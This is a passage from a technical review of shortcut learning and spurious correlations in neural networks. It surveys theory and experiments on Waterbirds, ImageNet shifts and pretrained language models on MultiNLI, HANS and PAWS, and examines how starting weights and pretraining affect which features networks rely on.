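In the XOR experiment, the hard feature was especially difficult to learn because no single bit correlates with it, the label contradicted it in a tenth of the examples, and there were only 256 training examples. The result is good evidence that a network can entirely fail to represent a predictive feature, but these conditions make it weak evidence about networks trained on cars and trucks.

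### How a correlation slows down learning

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, explain why moving from 99% to 100% makes such a difference. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples, and the network has already learned to use it as well as possible. It then gives the spurious answer a probability of λ. With the usual loss, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network gives the wrong answer. This is 1 − λ for the majority examples and λ for the minority ones. Weighting each by its share of the data, the gradient towards the core feature is proportional to

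λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a spurious correlation, the gradient would be 1/2, so the correlation multiplies it by 4λ(1 − λ). That leaves 19% of the original gradient at a correlation of 95%, 4% at 99% and nothing at 100%. The argument assumes the network finishes learning the spurious feature before it starts on the core one. The two phases can overlap, which may be how the network learned about 7s and 9s at perfect correlation.

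Qiu and colleagues tested spurious-feature reliance with parity features, where the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of selected bits have a certain value. Selecting more bits makes the feature harder to learn. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and received new examples at every step. Even when the spurious correlation was 99%, they eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Simpler spurious features delayed this learning more, and the delay grew abruptly beyond a certain correlation strength. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance.

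This suggests that the small dataset and the strong correlation both contribute to the failure on Waterbirds. A network that learns about the birds this slowly may memorize the 240 mismatched images before it learns anything general from them.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar prediction by treating learning as data compression. The total length to minimize is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed wherever the rule is uncertain or wrong. A complex rule is worth learning only if it saves more in corrections than it adds in length. For example, a spurious feature that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of corrections per example, against 0.08 bits at 99%. A perfect but more complex core feature would therefore need about 3.5 times as many examples to be worth learning when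 the spurious feature is right 99% of the time as when it is right 95% of the time. If the spurious feature were always right, the core feature would never be worth learning. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark. Their theory also predicts that more data can hurt if it makes a complex but unreliable feature worth learning.

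### Other causes

Besides correlation and complexity, a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, affects how much networks rely on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish availability from how well a feature predicts the label. They generated data from two features and made one more available by amplifying its signal. Since the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured bias as reliance beyond that of the ideal classifier. When the amplification was strong enough, networks preferred a feature that was right 85% of the time to one that was right 90% of the time. In images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger object even when it was the less predictive one. A background usually fills more of a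 photograph than a bird does, so size might contribute to the failure on Waterbirds.

Hermann and colleagues also found more bias in deeper networks, but *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that networks with more capacity relied less on the spurious feature at a given task difficulty. Depth is not the same as capacity, and the datasets also differed, so it is too early to say whether larger networks are more or less prone to shortcuts.

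The optimizer also has an effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their Dominoes networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately, and found that Adam gave a better readout of the core feature on Dominoes. For a small network on two-dimensional data, they prove that gradient descent learns a straight boundary using one feature, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent boundary using both. Hermann and Lampinen used plain gradient descent in the XOR experiment, so part of that failure may be due to the optimizer.

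Even at 100% correlation, a different training procedure can recover some of the missing information. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds on digits paired with cars and trucks, with a constraint that pushed later rounds towards different features. The vehicles were much easier to identify from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round ones.

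Findings differ on how cleanly networks separate the two features once they have learned both. Qiu and colleagues found that largely different units handled the core and spurious features, and that last-layer retraining worked by reducing the weight on the spurious units. But *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found the features heavily mixed in networks trained on Dominoes with CIFAR-10 photographs. On its measure of how far predictions depend on the core feature alone, last-layer retraining raised the score only from 69.9% to 81.6%. Being able to read the core feature from a network's representation doesn't guarantee that retraining the last layer will remove the spurious feature's influence.

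### How far this carries over to photographs

Constructed data are good for finding causes, because a researcher can change the correlation and keep everything else the same. These data can't show how often natural tasks have a 99% correlation or a core feature as hard as XOR, since the researcher chooses both. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. In a photograph, it is often unclear where one feature ends and another begins. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their core and spurious features are completely separate, which may not be true of real data.

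Natural tasks can also contain several shortcuts at once, whereas the standard Dominoes set-up is designed around a single one. On Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the class imbalance, with far more landbirds than waterbirds, acted as a shortcut in addition to the background.

The simpler feature is not always obvious. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the background defined the label and the bird was the spurious feature. When the two agreed in every training image, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 36.1%, close to the 38.4% on the usual task. Neither feature dominated as the digit does in Dominoes, where WGA falls to 0%. But these networks started from ImageNet weights, which already made birds easy to recognize, so how easy a feature is to learn depends on the starting weights as well as on the images.

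## What theory says about the effect of the starting weights

Pretraining affects a fine-tuned network only through the weights at which fine-tuning starts. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) proved a theorem specifying when the starting weights still matter after training a logistic regression classifier. They concluded that pretraining shouldn't be expected to fix a network's reliance on spurious features, which seems hard to reconcile with the large gains pretraining brings on Waterbirds.

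### The theorem

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results. The sum w·x is the score, and the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). With labels y of +1 or −1, training minimizes the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x)).

The theorem assumes that the training inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than there are features, so there is at least one direction in which the inputs never vary. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. This rules out data that some set of weights classifies perfectly, because scaling up those weights would always lower the loss further.

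Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to

ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights orthogonal to W),

where w* lies in W and depends only on the data. The proof rests on the form of the gradient:

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step of gradient descent moves the weights within W, the span of those inputs. The part of the weights orthogonal to W therefore keeps its starting value. The part within W ends at w* from any starting point, because the loss depends only on this part and has a single lowest point in W.

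So the starting weights have no lasting effect on the scores of inputs within W, but they can determine the model's answer on other inputs.

### An example with two features

The following example does not come from the paper. Each input has a core feature and a spurious feature, written (core, spurious), and the only training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The label matches their sign 90% of the time. The score of (1, 1) is w₁ + w₂, and the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 90%, which requires

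w₁ + w₂ = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. Every gradient points along (1, 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference keeps its initial value.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (1, −1) | Probability of the positive label on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2.10, 0.10) | 2.20 | 2.00 | 88% |
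| (0, 2) | (0.10, 2.10) | 2.20 | −2.00 | 12% |
| (0, 0) | (1.10, 1.10) | 2.20 | 0 | 50% |

The first classifier started out relying on the core feature, the second on the spurious one and the third on neither. All three fit the training data equally well, and no test on similar data could distinguish them. But the first two gave opposite answers when the features conflicted.

If the label always matched the sign, the loss would have no minimum and the sum of the weights would keep growing. But their difference would stay at its starting value, so the scores on (1, −1) would be the same as in the table.

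Now suppose that 1% of the training inputs are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with a label that matches the sign of the core feature 90% of the time. These inputs fix the difference w₁ − w₂ at ln 9 as well. The final weights are then (2.20, 0) from any starting point, and would be the same if these inputs made up half of the data.

The speed of learning does depend on the share of conflicting inputs, because the gradient that changes the difference between the two weights is proportional to that share. With a step size of 0.1 on the average loss, a classifier that starts from (0, 2) needs about 1,700 steps before it gives the core feature's answer on (1, −1). If half of the inputs were conflicting, it would need about 34. A classifier that starts from (2, 0) gives this answer from the beginning. So if training stops early, the starting weights can still matter, even though by the theorem they won't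 in the end.

### In-support and out-of-support shifts

The example applies fairly directly to goal misgeneralization. If the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behaviour throughout training, as with a coin that is always at the end of the level, the training data can't determine which one the system learns, so the starting weights do. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in a few training situations, the theorem predicts that the starting weights won't matter once training has converged.

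Starting weights can also be harmful. *LEVI* (2024) considers a pretrained classifier with a weight on a spurious feature that is absent from the fine-tuning data. No gradient changes that weight, so the classifier still relies on the feature after fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an example from Salman and colleagues, who fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls and CIFAR-10 does not, yet the fine-tuned network was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the image, unlike a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

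Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks by distinguishing two kinds of change between training and deployment. In an in-support shift, every input that can occur after the change could reasonably have occurred in training. For example, 90% of cats might be indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors in the training photographs, with the proportions reversed in deployment. An out-of-support shift brings inputs that could not have occurred in training, such as night-time photographs for a classifier trained only on daytime ones. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts, where a network has to extrapolate, but not with biases in the training data.

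This rule follows only informally from the theorem, because the rule is about which inputs could occur and the theorem is about linear combinations of the training inputs. If the training inputs in the example were (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with noisy labels, they would determine both weights even though (1, −1) never occurs. A shift can therefore be out-of-support without the starting weights having any influence.

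### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule with a measure called effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch with different architectures and recipes often show a regular relationship between their accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data. If one converts both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the relationship is often close to a straight line with some slope a and intercept b. The effective robustness of a pretrained network is its accuracy on shifted data beyond what this line predicts:

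ER = Acc_shifted − Φ(a Φ⁻¹(Acc_ordinary) + b).

Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. A network trained from scratch would then have a shifted accuracy of 63% if its ordinary accuracy were 80%, and 78% if its ordinary accuracy were 90%. A pretrained network with 90% ordinary accuracy and 78% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of zero, although it is 15 points more accurate on shifted data than the from-scratch network with 80% ordinary accuracy.

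They built four shifts by modifying ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind | Effective robustness after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | Half of the classes are rare | The other classes are rare | In-support | Close to zero |
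| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch and evaluated at several points during training. The pretrained networks had the same architecture, and some came from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The results fit the rule well, with two exceptions that matter for Waterbirds.

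In one exception, the pretrained networks showed some effective robustness when the bias was stronger, with a class-specific tint on 90% of the training images instead of 50%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is close to an out-of-support one, because randomly tinted images are rare in training, and that pretrained networks may extrapolate better from these few examples.

The other exception was a CLIP network that the researchers set up to recognize the ImageNet classes before any fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it with a low learning rate or for few passes through the data, it kept substantial effective robustness even under the spurious tint. The researchers consider these settings unreasonable in practice because accuracy was generally lower on both ordinary and shifted images.

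They also compared 78 ImageNet networks trained from scratch with 55 that others had pretrained on different data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had been pretrained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained network had an effective robustness above 1.80%. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, some had much higher effective robustness.

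To separate the two kinds of shift within one dataset, they trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary ImageNet images from shifted ones. They counted a shifted image as out-of-support if the classifier's output implied it was more than five times as likely to come from the shifted dataset as from ordinary ImageNet. In both ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones, even when they reweighted the images to match the two groups in difficulty. However, only 162 of about 51,000 sketches counted as in-support.

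ImageNet-V2 is less clear evidence for the rule than it appears from the 1.80% figure. The classifier marked 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images as out-of-support, and pretraining gave very little effective robustness on those either. The researchers think this is because the dataset looks much like ImageNet and may just contain harder images, which leaves little for better extrapolation to improve.

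### Combining pretraining with less biased data

If pretraining mainly helps with extrapolation, it should combine well with methods that remove bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the satellite images, where the test images come from later years than the training images and some regions are rare. Pretraining and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two methods mostly corrected different images. This suggests that pretraining may have helped on satellite images in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues partly because it improved extrapolation to later years.

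In an experiment on CelebA, researchers used an image-editing program to change the hair in photographs of women from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. Each training set contained both the original and the edited version of each photograph, so that only hair colour predicted the label. A CLIP network fine-tuned on 64 of these images had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It also classified men's hair much more accurately than networks trained from scratch on images of women, even when those networks had many more training images.

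The network probably learned little about hair from the 64 images. It started as a working classifier, built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", and the reported settings imply only about 16 weight updates. The small dataset may have worked partly because training on it was too brief to erase much of what the network had already learned. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such datasets, so the procedure used more than 64 images. Still, the result is good evidence that training a pretrained network on a biased dataset can leave it worse than training it on a tiny unbiased one.

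### Why pretraining helps on Waterbirds

Waterbirds nominally has an in-support shift, because all four combinations of bird and background occur in training and only their frequencies change. Yet in experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 4.5% to 80.1%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Effective robustness compares networks at equal ordinary accuracy, but this gain in worst-group accuracy comes from comparing pretrained networks with networks that were 30 points less accurate on average. On CelebA, where networks trained from scratch reach high accuracy, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave very little effective robustness.

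It would be hard to make the same comparison on Waterbirds, because the baseline isn't a straight line. Many of the networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on it had a WGA of about 20%, almost regardless of their average accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 networks on each of several datasets and found a curved relationship between accuracy on majority and minority groups. On Waterbirds and two other datasets with spurious correlations, the relationship stayed curved after the Φ⁻¹ conversion. In their controlled experiments, a stronger spurious correlation made it more curved. They also found ranges in which networks with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy. Measured against a straight line, a pretrained network could therefore have high or low effective robustness just because it is more accurate.

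The two measures also quantify different things. A pretrained network that makes far fewer errors on waterbirds on land can have an effective robustness of zero, if a network trained from scratch to the same ordinary accuracy would make just as few. That zero matters little if nobody can train such a network from 4,795 images.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the theorem's assumptions, which fit deep networks poorly.

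The theorem compares two sets of starting weights on the same features, but pretraining a deep network also changes the features. Freezing the network and training only the last layer would match the theorem's setting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) did this for Waterbirds, fitting logistic regressions to the features of a pretrained ResNet-18. For such a regression, the theorem is about the starting weights of the last layer. It doesn't compare ImageNet features with features learned from scratch. The last-layer retraining results of Izmailov and colleagues show that ImageNet features are much better.

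Even with fixed features, the outcome can depend on how one trains the last layer. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that stochastic gradient descent on the features of pretrained networks can produce drastically different linear classifiers for Waterbirds, some with higher worst-group accuracy. Either training stopped before it converged or the loss had no minimum. A missing minimum is plausible because a linear classifier with thousands of features may be able to classify all 4,795 training images perfectly.

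**A few examples that settle the matter.** In the two-feature example, even rare conflicting inputs fix both weights. But a network has many other features that it can use to fit 56 waterbirds on land. Suppose we add a third feature for something that these training images share by chance, such as a certain kind of branch. The training inputs are now ±(1, 1, 0) and ±(1, −1, 2), and labels still match the core feature 90% of the time. The data fix two combinations of the three weights, so the starting weights matter again:

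| Starting weights | Final weights | Score on (1, 1, 0) | Score on (1, −1, 2) | Score on a new input (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2.13, 0.07, 0.07) | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| (0, 2, 0) | (0.80, 1.40, 1.40) | 2.20 | 2.20 | −0.60 |

Both classifiers fit the conflicting training examples equally well, but the second uses the branch to do so and still follows the spurious feature on a new conflicting input. So the theorem itself allows pretraining to have a large effect on Waterbirds if the few mismatched images don't determine the weight on the bird. A new waterbird on land is in-support in the sense that such images occur in training, but it may be quite unlike the 56 in the training set.

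The number of counterexamples differs greatly between the two sets of experiments. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so the spurious-tint experiment had about 640 randomly tinted images per class at the standard setting and 128 at the stronger one. Pretraining began to help at the stronger setting. Waterbirds has 184 and 56 images in its two minority groups, so it is closer to that setting than to the standard one.

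**Full convergence.** Networks learn rare examples late. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Average accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving around the fifth pass through the data, but accuracy on examples that break a spurious pattern kept rising until about the tenth. Training loss on such examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. If training stops when average accuracy levels off, the starting weights are likely to have more influence than the theorem allows. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation for Waterbirds, however, since a pretrained ResNet-50 that classified every training image correctly still had a WGA of only 60.0%.

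The theorem concerns a linear model, but a deep network changes its features during training, which may make it more sensitive to the majority examples. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared ordinary training with a regime in which a network behaves almost like a linear model. Early in training, the nearly linear networks relied less on the spurious correlation than the ordinary ones, even when both were equally accurate on the examples that contained it. The theorem may therefore understate how strongly a deep network favours the spurious feature before it has learned much from the minority groups.

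The Waterbirds results conflict with the simplest reading of the theory in another way. If pretraining mattered only where training never separates the two features, it should help most at a correlation of 100%. But Kirichenko and colleagues got a WGA of only 38.4% from a pretrained ResNet-50 at 100%, so pretraining added at most 38.4 points there. At 95%, it added about 76 points in the experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues. The two studies used different architectures and training recipes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pretraining helps more when there are a few counterexamples than when there are none.

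## Text classifiers, where pretraining helps without supplying a ready feature

Text classifiers also gain a lot from pretraining, but for a different reason than on Waterbirds, where most pretrained networks could already tell the birds apart. On MultiNLI, a pretrained BERT that has not trained on the task scores close to chance after last-layer retraining, lower than a from-scratch network that has trained on it. After a few passes through the training data, the pretrained BERT scores far higher than the from-scratch network.

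The label in MultiNLI is whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence go with contradiction, as the group sizes in the training set show:

| Label | No negation | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

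Negation is a much weaker shortcut than the background is on Waterbirds. Only 7% of the examples contain it, and 76% of those are contradictions. A classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever it found a negation word and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38.1% of the training set, compared with 33.4% for always answering "entailment". A network has to use something else in the sentences to do much better.

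### Scores with and without pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base on MultiNLI from random weights and from two sets of pretrained weights, with five passes through the data each time. These are the results in percent:

| Starting weights | Average accuracy | WGA as trained | WGA after last-layer retraining | Decodability of negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 |
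| Pretrained on English Wikipedia and books | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages | 80.5 | 62.1 | 72.0 | 83.9 |

Pretraining adds 40 points to worst-group accuracy (WGA) as trained and 28 points after last-layer retraining. The choice of pretraining text matters much less.

The network trained from scratch learned more than the negation shortcut, since its average accuracy is well above 38.1%, but it may have learned other shortcuts too. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, mention that seemingly unrelated words in the second sentence, such as "sleeping", also help predict the label on this kind of task. Last-layer retraining balanced the groups only for negation, so even the 45.4% may partly reflect such words.

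The training recipe probably also lowered the from-scratch network's accuracy. Tu and colleagues trained a randomly initialized BERT-Base with twice the learning rate, up to 20 passes and 393,000 training examples instead of about 206,000, and it reached an average accuracy of 67.9%. The same network with pretraining still scored almost 17 points higher.

The negation feature was easiest to decode from the network trained from scratch, but it can also become easier to decode from a pretrained one. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a pretrained BERT-Base with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, its average accuracy fell to 74.5% and the decodability of negation rose to 94.4%. With even stronger weight decay, both features became hard to decode. Perhaps a network that classifies the sentences well uses less of its final representation for individual words.

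### What the pretrained weights contained

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a new last layer to the starting weights, before any training on MultiNLI, with these results in percent:

| What the new layer predicts | Chance | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, before training | 33.3 | 37.4 | 34.4 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Label, after training | 33.3 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
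| Negation, before training | 50 | 69.9 | 57.6 | 77 | 66.4 |
| Negation, after training | 50 | 83.6 | 81 | 80 | 68.3 |

Before training on MultiNLI, BERT-Base had about 10% of the margin by which its final score exceeded chance. The figure was about 3% for BERT-Large and 55% for DeBERTa-Large, a later relative of BERT. The equivalent figure for the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is 89%.

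The starting score doesn't reliably predict the final one, either. BERT-Large started slightly below BERT-Base and finished above it. BERT-Base started 8 points below the from-scratch network's final score but finished 28 points above it after the same number of passes through the same data. Its advantage must have come from something in the pretrained weights that a linear readout of the final features didn't capture.

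Part of the explanation may be which vector the output layer receives. A transformer produces a vector for every word at every layer, but the standard classification version of BERT, which Izmailov and colleagues used, passes on only the final vector of a marker at the start of the input. During pretraining, this vector was used to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. It was not directly trained to encode whether two sentences contradict each other.

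The negation scores support this explanation. BERT almost certainly represents the word "never" somewhere, since it uses the word to predict those around it. Yet the readout for negation scored only 69.9% on BERT-Base and 57.6% on BERT-Large before training. If the readout misses even the presence of a word, a low score on the relation between two sentences is weak evidence that the network lacks that information.

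A better choice of layer or word probably would not close the whole gap, though, because the relation depends on comparing two sentences, and the individual word vectors may contain only the information needed for that comparison, not its result. Fitting the same readout to every layer and every word vector would show whether it does, but Izmailov and colleagues report no such test. More generally, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that researchers have extensively criticized measuring linguistic information by training a classifier to predict it from a representation.

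### Decodable features and readily learned ones

In the opposite case, information is decodable but the fine-tuned network doesn't use it. Lovering and colleagues start from the example of a BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI that judged "the lawyer followed the judge" to entail "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet other researchers could decode who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

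Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine which feature a fine-tuned network uses: how easily the network can extract the core feature compared with the spurious one, and how many training examples count against the shortcut by containing the spurious feature without the core one.

They measure extractability by description length. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the texts. The labels go out in blocks, and those in the first block cost one bit each. Before each later block, both sides train a classifier on all the labels sent so far, and a label then costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gives it. The total is

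MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where n₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later examples. If the classifier soon gives correct labels a probability of 99%, the next 1,000 labels cost about 15 bits. At 60%, they cost 737 bits. A feature that takes many examples to learn therefore has a long description, even if the network eventually learns it perfectly.

Lovering and colleagues updated all of the network's weights when training these classifiers, so their measure shows how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature. Last-layer retraining instead shows whether a linear classifier can already extract the feature from frozen features. On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining does badly with BERT's starting weights, but the comparison with random weights suggests that fine-tuning from them picks up the feature quickly.

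Their first experiment trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about equally easy to extract, the networks made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained the spurious feature alone. A second core feature, whether the first number equalled the last, had a description about 1,000 times as long as the spurious feature's. With that core feature, the networks kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contained the spurious feature alone.

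In the main experiment, classifiers judged whether English sentences were grammatical. Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of 2,000 training examples from three rules of grammar. For instance, the core feature might be whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious one whether the sentence is long. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a fine-tuned network reached an F-score above 0.99, then compared this share with the ratio MDL(spurious)/MDL(core). The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so the networks tended to need fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. In the most favourable cases, T5 used the core feature even when the two features agreed in every training example.

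These correlations are good evidence that extractability predicts which feature a network will use, but they are less surprising than they may look. Lovering and colleagues estimated MDL(core) for the English sentences by training the network to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, which is much the same as learning from the counterexamples. They also say they haven't shown that extractability causes a network to use a feature. An experiment that changed extractability before fine-tuning could test this.

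The networks could learn each feature in isolation but sometimes ignored the harder one when both were available. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if a feature isn't extractable enough after pretraining. The MultiNLI results are consistent with this, as long as "extractable" doesn't mean "decodable by a linear classifier".

### How much pretraining it takes to prefer the core feature

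Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how extractability and preference develop during pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa, a network closely related to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three networks at each data size. They also used the public RoBERTa-Base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

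They fine-tuned these networks on 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", while the negative sentences have neither. The training data fit both rules equally well, but the two rules give opposite answers on the test sentences. The score is the correlation between the network's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the network always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule.

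As a control, they first fine-tuned each network on each feature separately and tested it on sentences with a different structure. Most of the networks did almost perfectly, but those with less than 100 million words of pretraining often failed to learn two syntactic features. For the other features, the networks' answers on the ambiguous tasks therefore show which rule they preferred, not just which one they could learn.

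Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones that supported only the linguistic rule:

| Pretraining data | Share of such examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
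| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% |

Without any such examples, only RoBERTa-Base followed the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Its preference also depended heavily on which surface feature was used. It usually didn't rely on the word "the", even where that word matched the label perfectly. But all the networks relied much more on title case than on the linguistic features, and few relied on sentence length.

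This is close to the theoretical case in which the training data never separate two features, so the starting weights determine which one the network uses. More pretraining moved those weights towards the linguistic feature, but the networks learned to detect that feature long before they tended to classify by it. The amount of text needed is uncertain because no network was pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The test sentences came from templates, and four linguistic features are a small sample.

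### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues studied a spurious feature that is more common in practice than title case. In MultiNLI, pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first are usually entailments. Their test set, HANS, contains pairs that all have this overlap, only half of which are entailments. They ran a second comparison on Quora questions, where the task is to recognize paraphrases and two questions with the same words usually are paraphrases. PAWS is the test set that breaks this pattern. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over five runs:

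| Network | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-Base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-Large, pretrained | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-Base, pretrained | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large, pretrained | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, pretraining raises BERT-Base's accuracy from chance to 62.5%, and larger networks with more pretraining do better. On PAWS, pretraining hardly helps, and BERT-Base does worse with it.

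The HANS gain seems to come from a very small part of the training data. In 727 MultiNLI training examples, about 0.2% of the set, every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the first does not entail the second. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailments with the most word overlap, 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained networks scored close to chance on HANS, like the networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a comparable drop.

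Pretrained BERT-Base's scores on the different kinds of HANS examples fit this explanation. In about 85% of the 727 counterexamples, the second sentence shares words with the first but doesn't copy a continuous piece of it. The model scored 75.8% on HANS examples of this kind, but 59.1% and 52.7% on the two kinds that are rare among the counterexamples.

The Quora training set contains fewer counterexamples for PAWS, only 247, and they are harder. PAWS sentences are about twice as long as those in HANS, and the two sentences in a typical pair differ only in that some words are swapped. When Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%.

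Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-Base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data eliminated most of this gain, lowering accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. So the additional data, like pretraining, mainly helped the network make better use of the counterexamples it already had.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps networks generalize from rare examples but doesn't enable them to extrapolate to unseen patterns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude almost the reverse from their ImageNet experiments, where pretraining helped with extrapolation but not with biases in the training data. They disagree partly because they test different kinds of extrapolation. An upside-down photograph of a dog still contains the core feature, which the network has to recognize. With the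 counterexamples removed, the difficulty in HANS is to prefer syntax to a shortcut that has almost always worked. The number of counterexamples also matters. The standard ImageNet experiment had hundreds per class, which was probably enough for a network trained from scratch to learn from.

The results of Warstadt and colleagues are easier to reconcile with those on HANS. RoBERTa-Base sometimes preferred a linguistic rule without seeing any counterexamples in training, but the rule concerned a single property of one sentence. Warstadt and colleagues point out that judging entailment takes a combination of syntax, meaning and world knowledge, so a model should need more pretraining to prefer that combination.

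### Larger language models

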